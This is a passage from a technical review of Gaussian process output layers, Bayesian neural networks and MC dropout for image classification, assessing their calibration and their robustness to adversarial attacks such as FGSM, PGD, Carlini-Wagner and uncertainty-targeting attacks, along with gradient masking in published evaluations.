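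Kernel settings also have a large effect. In a GP with amplitude 1 and one noise-free observation, a new input whose features lie at distance 3 from that observation has a variance of 0.9999 with a length scale of 1, 0.89 with a length scale of 2, and 0.22 with a length scale of 6. In a deep kernel, doubling all the features has the same effect as halving the length scale. The best length scale therefore depends on the architecture and the spectral cap.

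The mean-field correction adds another constant. In theory, the factor that multiplies the logit's variance is π/8 ≈ 0.39, but Postels and colleagues list a factor of 30 for their CIFAR-10 experiments with SNGP. With two classes, a logit of 4 and a variance of 1, raising the factor from π/8 to 30 lowers the predicted probability from 0.967 to 0.67. If the variance were the same for every input, the correction would be equivalent to temperature scaling. Comparing a tuned SNGP with an unscaled softmax therefore partly measures the effect of tuning.

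### Results from 2026 and the scale of the evidence

Newer applications have not settled how well calibrated these models are. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) compared SNGP with a plain network and MC dropout on digital pathology images. It reports that SNGP had similar accuracy and good calibration on familiar data, and substantially better OOD detection. It did not include deep ensembles, the stronger baseline in most of the earlier tests.

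Constraining the features can also fail outside image classification. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), which used brain recordings of people imagining movements, DDU and DUQ detected unfamiliar data less well than a plain softmax, MC dropout and ensembles. The paper's text calls softmax the best method, but its pairwise comparison ranks MC dropout higher. Neither DDU nor DUQ contains a GP, so the result is evidence about feature distances and densities, not GP layers.

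In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP "medium to high" for both calibration and OOD detection. They rate deep ensembles "high" and MC dropout and BNNs "medium" for both. They give a single "high" rating for detection to DUQ, DDU and DUE, the variational GP on constrained features, and cite only the DDU paper for it. That paper's main CIFAR comparison omits DUE and shows DUQ detecting SVHN slightly less well than the plain softmax. Postels and colleagues also excluded DUE, saying it would add little to the SNGP results. There is therefore much less independent evidence for DUE than its rating suggests.

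The largest network with a GP output layer in these experiments is BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. Most of the image results come from CIFAR photographs, which are 32 × 32 pixels. DDU was also tested on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images. On a deliberately difficult set of unfamiliar images, its AUROC was 0.59 with a ResNet-50 and 0.63 with a wider network, not far above chance, while a three-network ensemble reached 0.55 and 0.58. That test did not include SNGP. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares SNGP with DDU, MC dropout and ensembles on ten datasets, but these are specialised collections, such as plankton images and MRI scans, and the comparison does not test very large models.

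There is even less calibration evidence for full DGPs. Van der Lende and colleagues note that full DGPs are hard to apply to images because images have so many pixels, and they propose putting the DGP on top of a convolutional network or a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). They leave the calibration of that combination to future work.

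## Do Gaussian process layers resist adversarial examples without adversarial training?

The calibration experiments did not use adversarial inputs. Several papers report that classifiers with a GP layer, trained only on clean data, also make fewer errors under attack than ordinary networks. But most of the attacks in those papers were weak or poorly suited to a GP, and attacks designed for GP classifiers have succeeded with small changes to the input.

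### Why an RBF kernel might help

The last layer of an ordinary network is linear. Each equal step that moves the features toward a wrong class therefore raises that class's relative score by the same amount, and an attack that takes enough steps produces a confident error. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) gives an example with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Three white-box attacks, each with 100 steps and a limit of 1/255 per pixel value, lowered CLIP's accuracy on most of 16 datasets. They also lowered the entropy of its predictions, which means CLIP was more confident on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

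A GP with an RBF kernel instead gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from its training data. If an attack moves the features out of one class's training region but not into another's, the entropy of the prediction should rise towards its maximum, which is log 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten classes.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, had already suggested that shallow networks of RBF units are immune to adversarial examples. Those networks generalise poorly, and the group found deeper ones difficult to train by gradient descent. Bradshaw and colleagues' GPDNN has an RBF kernel and is about as accurate as an ordinary convolutional network, so they could use it to test the idea on a useful classifier.

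A GP layer could help by keeping the predicted class correct under larger perturbations, or by reporting low confidence when the class is wrong. Robust accuracy measures only the first effect.

### The GPDNN on digits and photographs

Bradshaw and colleagues attacked a GPDNN and a matching ordinary network on MNIST. Both were small models with two convolutional layers, and neither was trained on adversarial examples. Under FGSM, the GPDNN's error rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's as the perturbation grew.

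They also generated FGSM examples against the ordinary network and tested the GPDNN on them. The GPDNN had a lower error and a better log likelihood than that network, and its entropy rose towards the maximum as the perturbations grew. But the attacked network is a weak baseline, because the examples were made for it. A deeper ordinary network, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, is a fairer comparison. It matched the GPDNN in error and log likelihood, so the GPDNN's remaining advantage on transferred examples was its higher entropy.

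The other attack was an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner. It looks for a perturbation μ that minimises

|μ|² + c·f(x + μ),

where f is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. The attack tries different values of the constant c to find the smallest perturbation that makes f negative, which changes the predicted class. Out of 1,000 attacks on the GPDNN, 381 found no such perturbation, while every attack on the ordinary network succeeded. The successful attacks on the GPDNN needed perturbations that were longer by 0.529 on average, in Euclidean distance. The pixel scale ran from −1 to 1, so this corresponds to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a single pixel by about a quarter of its range gives a perturbation of that length.

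Because the attack stops just after the class changes, its examples lie close to the decision boundary. In the successful examples, the correct digit still had a geometric mean probability of 44% under the GPDNN and 49% under the ordinary network (average log likelihoods of −0.83 and −0.72). The attack therefore measures how far away the boundary is, but doesn't test whether a larger perturbation would produce a confident error.

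The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the base network was much less accurate, with an error above 20% on clean images. Bradshaw and colleagues tested FGSM with perturbations starting at about one brightness level out of 256. The GPDNN did better than the ordinary network, but they describe both as very fragile. Failed Carlini–Wagner attacks fell from 381 to 207 out of 1,000, and the average extra distance fell to 0.071 on the scale from 0 to 1.

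### Claims for other GP models

*Decision making under uncertainty with convolutional deep Gaussian processes* (Jain and Anumasa, 2020) makes the main claim of robustness for DGPs in the strict sense. A convolutional DGP stacks GP layers that compare small patches of an image instead of whole images. Jain and Anumasa report that it was more robust than ordinary convolutional networks, Bayesian convolutional networks and plain DGPs, and that it gave better uncertainty estimates under attack. The abstract doesn't give the attack, the dataset or the perturbation size, without which a claim of robustness means little.

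Anumasa and Srijith (2021), in *Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Modelling in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, put a GP output layer on a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). A neural ODE replaces the separate blocks of a residual network with a continuous transformation, which a numerical solver computes in small steps. They tested the model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against FGSM and PGD attacks, using 2,000 test images for each attack and perturbation limits from 0.05 to 0.3 on normalised images.

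Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the best GP models were much more accurate than the standard neural ODE, but the solver contributed more than the GP. One of these models was 52% more accurate than the standard one, while using an adaptive solver in the first block, without any GP, improved accuracy by 30%. If these figures are percentage points, the GP layer added the remaining 22. The solver also mattered under FGSM, where a neural ODE without a GP kept 60.2% accuracy with a fourth-order solver and 46.8% with a simpler one at a perturbation limit of 0.05.

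The model with the highest entropy on unfamiliar images had a GP layer but no adaptive solver, and it was less robust under attack than the GP models with an adaptive solver. This fits the earlier point that uncertainty and robustness are different properties. These models also draw samples to make predictions, so their uncertainty estimates aren't deterministic.

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tested GP classifiers that had no neural network and applied an RBF kernel directly to the raw inputs. The four tasks were spam filtering, detecting malware in PDF files, distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, and distinguishing 1s from 9s. They attacked the classifiers with examples transferred from other models and with two white-box attacks of their own. One, a version of FGSM, followed the gradient of the GP's latent mean. The other changed the most influential feature,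 then the next, until the predicted class flipped.

In a two-class problem, an attack only needs to follow the latent mean, because the variance can pull the probability towards 0.5 but not past it. The feature-by-feature attack had to change 2.8 pixels on average to turn a 3 into an 8 or the reverse, compared with 1.1 for a similar attack on an ordinary network. The GP classifier took more changes to fool than the network on three of the four tasks, but 2.8 pixels out of 784 is still very few.

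They then tried to detect attacks by rejecting any input whose latent mean or variance fell outside the range covering 95% of the clean test data. This worked well on spam, except against Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The results were mixed for 1s and 9s, and poor for malware and for 3s and 8s. On the malware task, most of the altered files were still classified correctly, so there were fewer successful attacks to detect. But many of the altered 3s and 8s were misclassified with no noticeable change in uncertainty.

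Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack was the most effective against all the GP-based classifiers. Grosse and colleagues suspect this is because the RBF kernel also measures Euclidean distance. An FGSM perturbation of 0.1 per pixel has a Euclidean length of 2.8 on a 784-pixel image. If the kernel has length scale 5 and amplitude 1, and the original image is the only training example and is noise-free, this perturbation raises the variance from 0 to 0.27. An optimised perturbation of length 0.5 raises it to only 0.01. A detector based on this variance therefore catches FGSM more easily than attacks that keep the Euclidean distance small.

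### Gradient masking

All the white-box attacks above rely on gradients, and an RBF kernel can make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues give the derivative of the kernel with respect to input feature i, for a training example x′:

∂k(x, x′)/∂xᵢ = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) k(x, x′) / l².

The slope includes the kernel value as a factor, so it approaches zero at large distances. With a length scale and amplitude of 1, the slope is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.033 at distance 3 and about 9 × 10⁻⁸ at distance 6. At distance 15, it is small enough to round to zero in single precision.

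Suppose a network produces two features, and the training images of class A lie at (0, 0) and those of class B at (10, 0). For a clean class A image with features (0, 0.5), almost all of the gradient comes from the class A data and points straight up, away from that data. Class B's contribution is about 10²⁰ times smaller. FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, but that gradient combines both contributions, so the larger one normally determines the sign. An attack that follows this gradient moves the features up to, say, (0, 5). There, class A's latent mean is only 0.000004, but class B's is smaller still. The model gives both classes a probability of about 50% and still predicts A, so the image counts as correctly classified. Moving the features to (10, 0) instead would have produced a confident error.

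Bradshaw and colleagues give a similar explanation for FGSM's failures on MNIST. They point out that moving an image away from one class does not necessarily bring it closer to another, and suggest that this effect is weaker on CIFAR-10, where the classes may not form such separate clusters. If they are right, the error rises slowly partly because the attack fails.

One of their own results supports the same conclusion. The GPDNN did worse on adversarial examples made for the ordinary network than on those made for the GPDNN itself. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and could also use the transferred examples, so a good white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack. When it does worse, gradient masking is a likely cause. The error curve for direct FGSM attacks therefore overstates the GPDNN's robustness.

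The robustmax likelihood probably made the Carlini–Wagner attack harder too. The attack requires logits, and a GPDNN has none, so Bradshaw and colleagues calculated the difference in logits that would give the same probabilities under a softmax. Because the robustmax sets a minimum probability for each class, that difference stays below about 9.1. Near this ceiling, it barely changes when the input does.

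For example, when the gap between the latent means of the two leading classes shrinks from 6 to 2 standard deviations of their difference, the slope of the converted difference grows by a factor of about 40,000. At a gap of 6, the term |μ|² dominates the attack's objective unless c is very large, so the attack may stay close to the original image. Bradshaw and colleagues used the default settings and caution that tuning might make the attack more effective. The 381 images on which the attack failed may therefore still have adversarial examples.

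An attacker can get around a flat kernel by using a substitute model, which removes the need to differentiate the GP. Grosse and colleagues trained an ordinary network to reproduce the internal representation of a GP-based model and then attacked the network. This substitute produced their most effective Euclidean attacks on GP classifiers.

Anumasa and Srijith's PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01. Without a random start, it could change a pixel by at most 0.1, even when the limit was 0.3, so the projection step would have no effect at limits of 0.1 or more. Yet they cited this step to explain why accuracy stopped falling beyond a certain limit. Random sampling in the GP layer can also make the attacker's gradient noisy. A stronger test would take more steps and average the gradient over several draws.

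A proof of robustness would avoid these problems because it doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) derives provable robustness bounds for GP classifiers.

### The feature extractor remains exposed

Even with perfect gradients, the argument for the RBF kernel is incomplete because it assumes that an attack moves the features away from all the training data. An attacker can instead move them into the training region of another class. The GP layer receives only the features, so if they look like those of an ordinary training image from the wrong class, its formulas should give a low variance and a confident wrong label.

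In the linear example from the introduction, changing every pixel by 0.1 shifted the score by 7.84. Suppose a GP with length scale 1 and amplitude 1 takes that score as its only feature and has two noise-free observations, −1 at feature value −4 and +1 at +4. The clean image has a score of −4.

| Change per pixel | Feature value | Latent mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
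| 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.0002 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 3.84 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The GP's predictions are highly uncertain at a change of 0.05, as hoped, but confident and wrong at 0.1. An experiment that stopped at 0.05 would therefore seem to strongly support the GP layer.

An attacker can also target the features directly, by choosing a training image of another class and minimising the squared distance between its features and those of the altered image. The gradient of that distance in feature space grows with distance, whereas the gradient of an RBF kernel vanishes at large distances. In the example with two features, it points from (0, 0.5) almost straight towards class B at (10, 0). The attack can therefore succeed where the GP's own loss provides no useful gradient. Bradshaw and colleagues did not try this kind of attack.

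Spectral normalisation limits how far a perturbation can move the features, but the limit is too loose to help much in a deep network. If every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.74. In the earlier example with 12 residual blocks, distances could grow by a factor of 130, so the bound allows the features to move by 226. At a length scale of 1, the kernel value between two training regions can be close to zero even when they are much closer together than that. The features may move far less than the bound allows, but then the protection comes from the trained network rather than the bound.

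### Attacks that keep the uncertainty low

A detector that rejects high-variance inputs gives the attacker a second task, to change the class without raising the variance. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote this task as an optimisation problem:

minimise |δ| subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x).

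A high-confidence, low-uncertainty example is an altered input that the classifier assigns to the wrong class with high confidence and with no more uncertainty than it had on the original. The attack targets a GP classifier because a GP's variance is smooth, whereas the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network changes erratically with the input, which makes the optimisation hard. A smooth variance with an exact formula therefore also helps the attacker.

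The tasks were spam filtering and distinguishing between the two items in each of four pairs: two pairs of digits from MNIST and two pairs of clothing items from a similar dataset. The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence was often about 0.948, just short of the target. Most of the altered images still looked like the originals.

Keeping the uncertainty low required little extra perturbation. When Grosse and colleagues added the uncertainty constraint, the average perturbation per feature grew from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s and 8s, stayed at 0.053 for 1s and 9s, and grew from 0.006 to 0.008 for spam. The perturbation was much larger, at 0.194, for one of the clothing tasks, telling trousers from ankle boots. The GP classifier was trained on only 750 examples and compared raw inputs, so these figures don't directly apply to a GP layer on a large network. But they show that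 a correctly computed GP variance is not a defence on its own.

The examples also fooled a BNN that was not used in the attack. The BNN misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. It was usually less confident when fooled by examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of Bayesian model learn similar uncertainty features and that neither measure works as a defence. They released the attack in the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

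Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, studied an attacker who only wants to make the model's uncertainty too low, whether or not the prediction is wrong. A doctor, for example, might then trust a prediction that needs checking. This is easier than changing the class as well. When an attack pushes an image across a decision boundary, the uncertainty usually rises first and falls only once the wrong class scores well above the others. An attacker who doesn't need to change the class can avoid that rise by strengthening whatever the model already predicts.

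The deterministic method in their experiments was DUQ, which predicts the class with the nearest centre in feature space and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. Moving the features close to another class's centre therefore changes the prediction and lowers the uncertainty together. Ledda and colleagues argue that DUQ is less robust than the sampling methods because the attacker faces no trade-off between these two goals and needs only one pass per gradient.

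The experiments on CIFAR-10 only partly support this argument. Under attacks with limits of 1/255 to 8/255, every method's uncertainty was much too low. When the test set also contained CIFAR-100 images, small perturbations of these unfamiliar images quickly made DUQ's uncertainty unreliable. However, the paper concludes that deep ensembles were the least robust method and MC dropout the most robust. An ensemble has no randomness at test time either, so this ranking still fits the idea that randomness makes the attack harder. Some of MC dropout's apparent advantage may come from noise in the attacker's gradients, which were averaged over 30 random passes.

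Ledda and colleagues also gave the attacks different budgets, using 150 steps of 0.002 against the sampling methods but only ten steps of 0.001 against DUQ. Ten such steps can change a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255, unless the attack starts from a random point. On the mixed test set, larger perturbation limits didn't reduce DUQ's accuracy to zero. They suggest that unfamiliar images lie too far from every centre for the attack to bring them close. The small step budget may explain at least part of this result, and a longer attack would probably have made DUQ look worse.

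### How far the DUQ result carries over

Gillis and Trappenberg note that DUQ, DDU and DUE all rely on distance-aware features, as SNGP does. In all of these models, an attacker can differentiate a single fixed network and move the features towards familiar ones. That part of the argument against DUQ therefore also applies to the GP output layers, even though DUQ is not a GP.

The link between confidence and low uncertainty carries over in a weaker form. DUQ, as *probly* (2026) describes it, has a single uncertainty measure. A GP has both a mean and a variance, and in principle an attack could change the mean while leaving the variance high. In GP regression, though, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this:

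μ(x)² ≤ (k(x, x) − s²(x)) · yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

The last factor depends only on the training data. If the variance s²(x) is close to the prior variance k(x, x), the first factor is close to zero, and so is the mean. A confident prediction therefore requires a variance below the prior variance. For example, with one noise-free observation of 2 and a prior variance of 1, the mean can be 1.8 only where the variance is 0.19 or less.

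An attacker who only maximises confidence in the wrong class therefore tends to lower the variance as well. This may be why the uncertainty constraint made so little difference in the attacks on GP classifiers. But with many training examples, the last factor in the inequality can be large, which allows a fairly large mean at a fairly high variance. A GP's variance may therefore still help detect some attacks that DUQ would miss.

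The results measured for DUQ can't be assumed to hold for SNGP or DDU. They come from one network architecture with its own training penalty, and Ledda and colleagues mention SNGP and DDU but did not attack them. Few other results support theirs. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), which studies adversarially trained models, says that only earlier work by the same authors had explored epistemic uncertainty in the context of adversarial robustness. That overlooks the two studies by Grosse and colleagues, but the literature is clearly small.

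### SNGP and DUE

*Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing SNGP, comparing it with DUQ, MC dropout, deep ensembles and two kinds of BNN. The attacker could only query the model, so it trained an ordinary network to imitate the model's decisions, ran PGD on the imitation with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, and gave the resulting inputs to the original model. Gradient masking in SNGP can't block this attack, but the attack's strength depends on how closely the imitation matches the original.

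On two-dimensional toy data with two crescent-shaped classes, all the models were about equally robust. On MNIST, some were substantially more robust than others, but the single-pass methods did not stand out as a group. To explain the difference, Penrod and colleagues built a dataset whose clusters lie along a line in a plane, much as natural images fill only a small part of pixel space. Perturbations along the line harmed all the models about equally. Perturbations away from the line harmed ensembles less than DUQ, because an ensemble's members have different boundaries there and some can compensate for others' errors, while DUQ has only one boundary. The perturbations in this last test were random shifts of a chosen size, so a real attacker could do more damage.

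Penrod and colleagues conclude that for data like natural images, uncertainty can generally be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments don't justify such a broad conclusion, because none of the attacks was designed to keep the uncertainty low. The high-confidence, low-uncertainty examples had evaded this kind of detection on MNIST digits four years earlier.

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack, one designed around the model's own variance, on SNGP or DUE in 2025 or 2026. Such an attack would not be hard to construct, since *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes a general method for any Bayesian model from which the attacker can draw predictions. The attacker chooses a target distribution over the outputs, such as 95% probability for a wrong class, and adjusts the input to minimise the divergence between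 the model's prediction and this target. Arce and colleagues report that attacks on predictive uncertainty were particularly effective.

Their method is difficult mostly because it has to estimate gradients through a prediction that can only be sampled. For simple models such as Bayesian linear regression, they use exact formulas instead. In that model, an input x has predictive variance xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ² for a fixed matrix Λ. SNGP's logit variance φᵀΣφ has the same form without the noise term, with random features φ in place of x. With the mean-field correction, SNGP's class probabilities are also an exact, differentiable function of the image. An attacker could run PGD directly on the corrected probability of a wrong class, which would favor both a higher logit and a lower variance.

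## How do Bayesian neural networks and MC dropout behave under attack?

A GP output layer with a closed-form prediction gives an attacker one exact gradient for each image. A BNN or a network with MC dropout gives a different gradient on each random pass, and it averages many passes to make a prediction. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone et al., 2025) proves that under ideal conditions this averaging protects a BNN from gradient attacks. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner et al., 2024) found almost no protection in practice.

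### The vanishing-gradient theorem

The proof starts from the data manifold, the set of realistic inputs, which for images has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. If a network's loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, the loss gradient along the manifold is zero too, so a gradient attack has to push the image off it. The training data don't determine how a network behaves off the manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues show that for any infinitely wide network that fits the data perfectly, another one fits them equally well and has the opposite off-manifold gradient. If the posterior gives both networks the same weight, the two gradients cancel.

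Suppose all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0, and the posterior consists of two networks with logits x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂, which agree on all the data. At the input (1, 0), lowering x₂ by 0.3 changes the first network's logit from 1 to −0.5 and flips its class. The second network's logit rises to 2.5, so the average class probability is 0.65 and the joint prediction doesn't change.

The theorem is about GPs, and it extends to BNNs because an infinitely wide BNN with Gaussian priors converges to a GP. If the GP has an RBF kernel with length scale l and the manifold is a flat subspace, moving an input a distance δ off the manifold multiplies its kernel value with every training input by exp(−δ²/2l²). This factor has zero slope at δ = 0, so the posterior mean has no off-manifold gradient. The factor is also always positive, so no off-manifold step of any size can change the sign of the mean.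 In this ideal case, the GP is robust in those directions, not just hard to attack with gradients. The kernel of an infinitely wide BNN also depends on the length of the input vector, so a large enough step might still change a BNN's prediction.

The theorem assumes that the data lie in a linear subspace, that the network is infinitely wide with independent Gaussian priors, and that predictions average over the true posterior. The off-manifold cancellation holds for a training set of any size, but the whole gradient vanishes only if the loss is also zero on the manifold, which in general requires unlimited data. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds, because with many kernels, only nearby training points influence a prediction. They also stress that the gradients cancel only on average, so each sampled network can still have a large gradient and be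 easy to attack.

MC dropout is further from these conditions than the other methods. For example, some corner pixels are black in every MNIST image, so the data don't constrain the weights on them. In the true posterior, those weights keep their prior distribution, which is symmetric around zero, so their effects cancel. In MC dropout, a random mask can switch a learned weight off but can't reverse its sign, so the effects aren't guaranteed to cancel.

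### Experiments in favour of the theorem

Bortolussi and colleagues compared ordinarily trained networks with two kinds of BNN, one using variational inference and the other using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a relative of the sampler that Havasi and colleagues used for DGPs. HMC is the most faithful method available, but it requires too much computation for large networks.

The 2022 preprint of *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* reports a toy test with data on a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average off-manifold gradient was 0.123 for ordinary training and between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC, depending on the assumed noise. The image networks also had one hidden layer of 512 units. The perturbation limit was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures in the same format. The last three columns give the share of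 test images on which each attack failed.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
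| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

The theorem would predict this ranking if a more faithful posterior cancels gradients better. But the HMC networks were less accurate on clean images. In a larger comparison of over 1,000 BNNs, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to FGSM, whereas in ordinary networks higher accuracy came with lower robustness. Bortolussi and colleagues also tried the ZOO attack, which estimates gradients from small changes in the output, and it too was less effective against the BNNs.

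An earlier version of the work, *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020), reported much higher numbers. An HMC network kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a limit of 0.1. Changing every pixel by +0.1 or −0.1 at random lowered the accuracy to 85%, and random noise did more damage than PGD in three of the paper's four comparisons. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective. But an attacker can also use random noise, so PGD missed adversarial examples that are easy to find, and the network's robust accuracy at that limit was at most 85%.

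### How to attack a model that changes on every pass

The standard attack on a random model is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages the gradient over many random passes before each step. In the linear example with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, FGSM shifted the score by 7.84. Suppose each random pass adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the gradient of each pixel. A gradient from a single pass then has the right sign for 58% of the pixels, and FGSM shifts the score by about 1.2. With an average of 20 passes, the sign is right for 81% of the pixels and the shift is about 4.9.

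A 40-step attack with 20 passes per step needs 800 passes through the network. This takes about 20 times as much compute as the same attack on a deterministic model, although the passes within each step can run in parallel.

Some attacks average the loss gradients of the sampled networks. Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the networks' predictions first and then differentiating the loss of that average, which is usually a stronger attack. Suppose an attack samples two networks and has already fooled one, so that the first gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and the second gives it 0.9. If their logits are equally sensitive to the input, averaging the loss gradients gives the fooled network about ten times as much influence as the other. Differentiating the loss of the average prediction instead gives the network that is still correct about nine times as much influence, so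 the attack concentrates on changing that network's prediction.

Several published defences lost much of their apparent robustness under attacks of this kind. Feng and colleagues report that Zimmermann showed this in 2019 for Adv-BNN, an adversarially trained BNN. Feng and colleagues also re-tested a BNN with a special regulariser, which Zhang and colleagues had evaluated with gradients from one randomly chosen network. They instead averaged the predictions of 20 sampled networks and corrected two other mistakes in the attack. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.16, accuracy fell from 44% to 24% under FGSM and from 11% to 4% under PGD.

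### Attacking Bayes

Feng and colleagues examined the public code for the experiments by Carbone and Bortolussi's group and found three problems. The code averaged gradients instead of predictions. The logits were so large that the softmax saturated numerically, and the gradient was exactly zero for many images. The code also applied the softmax twice, because a BNN outputs averaged probabilities while standard attack software expects logits. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%, which distorts the loss that the attack is meant to increase.

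After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, 40-step PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 2.2%, compared with 97% in the original paper. For variational inference, accuracy fell to 0.07%, compared with 93.8%. Carbone and colleagues state a perturbation limit of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues' appendix gives 0.3 for the corrected attack, so the drops combine the effect of the corrections with that of a perturbation up to three times as large. The code that Feng and colleagues quote has 0.3 as its default, which may explain the mismatch.

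Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs with HMC, MC dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference. The last is a newer method that regularises the functions a network computes instead of its individual weights. Each attack step averaged the predictions of ten posterior samples. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

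| Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | Detection score under PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% | not tested |
| HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 60.2% |
| MC dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 27.3% |
| Variational inference | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 20.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 41.9% | 0.6% | 17.5% |

Under PGD, none of the BNNs was more accurate than the ordinary network. The same was true on Fashion-MNIST with a limit of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a ResNet-18 kept 4.2% accuracy with MC dropout and about 5% with either form of variational inference.

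The last column measures how well uncertainty separates attacked images from clean ones. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of both, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If every attacked image is misclassified, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. PGD+ first changes the predicted class, then spends another 40 steps lowering the uncertainty within the same perturbation limit. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) has since used PGD+ to test adversarially trained BNNs.

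For most methods, the second stage was hardly necessary. PGD aimed only at changing the predicted class already lowered MC dropout's detection score to 24.6%, well below chance. MC dropout would have looked excellent if tested only with FGSM, where it scored 83.3%, because FGSM doesn't push the image far enough into the wrong class for the uncertainty to fall again, as PGD does.

Attacks on the uncertainty alone also worked. For CIFAR-10 networks tested with SVHN house numbers as unfamiliar images, perturbing only the unfamiliar images lowered the detection score from about 79% to 15%. Arce and colleagues attacked a variational BNN on MNIST, trying both to raise and to lower its entropy. They found it easier to make the BNN uncertain about digits than certain about unfamiliar images from notMNIST, but small perturbations still severely damaged its ability to tell the two apart.

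### What the two sides disagree about

Feng and colleagues accept the theorem and object only to the experiments that seemed to confirm it in finite networks. The two sides disagree about how close a real BNN comes to meeting the theorem's conditions and how strong an attack is needed to test this.

Attack strength explains more of the results than any other factor. In their final version, Bortolussi and colleagues still sum the gradients of the individual losses, which is the weaker form of averaging. This may be why the iterative attacks hardly improved on FGSM against their HMC networks. ZOO avoids exact gradients, but it needs measurable changes in the output, so a saturated softmax could defeat it as well.

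Perturbation size also matters, because a model can resist small perturbations and fail under larger ones. The table of favourable results uses limits of 0.1 and 0.05, where Feng and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.1. Feng and colleagues also tested smaller limits and saw no marked advantage for BNNs, but robustness at those limits varied a lot with random seeds and training settings. They used convolutional networks, while Bortolussi and colleagues used fully connected ones, so the favourable HMC result at a limit of 0.1 has still not been directly re-tested with the stronger attack. Feng and colleagues credit the first negative result to a 2021 thesis by Blaas, which found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

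A poor posterior can't fully explain the failures, because HMC was as bad as the approximate methods at keeping the right class. HMC was better at detection, however. Under PGD+, its detection score on MNIST was 60%, which is better than chance, while the approximate methods scored between 17% and 28%. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe all the methods as failing. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC again scored highest, but its 41% was below chance. Their HMC run was small, with 10,000 training images, 100 posterior samples and a network of about 100,000 parameters. A longer run or a larger network might do better, but few people have the computing power to use it.

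### MC dropout as a detector

Researchers tried early on to detect adversarial examples with MC dropout. They reasoned that an altered image lies off the data manifold, where the random forward passes should disagree. According to Feng and colleagues' survey, Feinman and colleagues proposed a dropout-based detector in 2017, and Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year. Carlini and Wagner's paper bypassed ten detection methods in all.

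In 2018, Smith and Gal tried to improve on this by separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They used the mutual information between the prediction and the weights:

I = H(average of p) − average of H(p),

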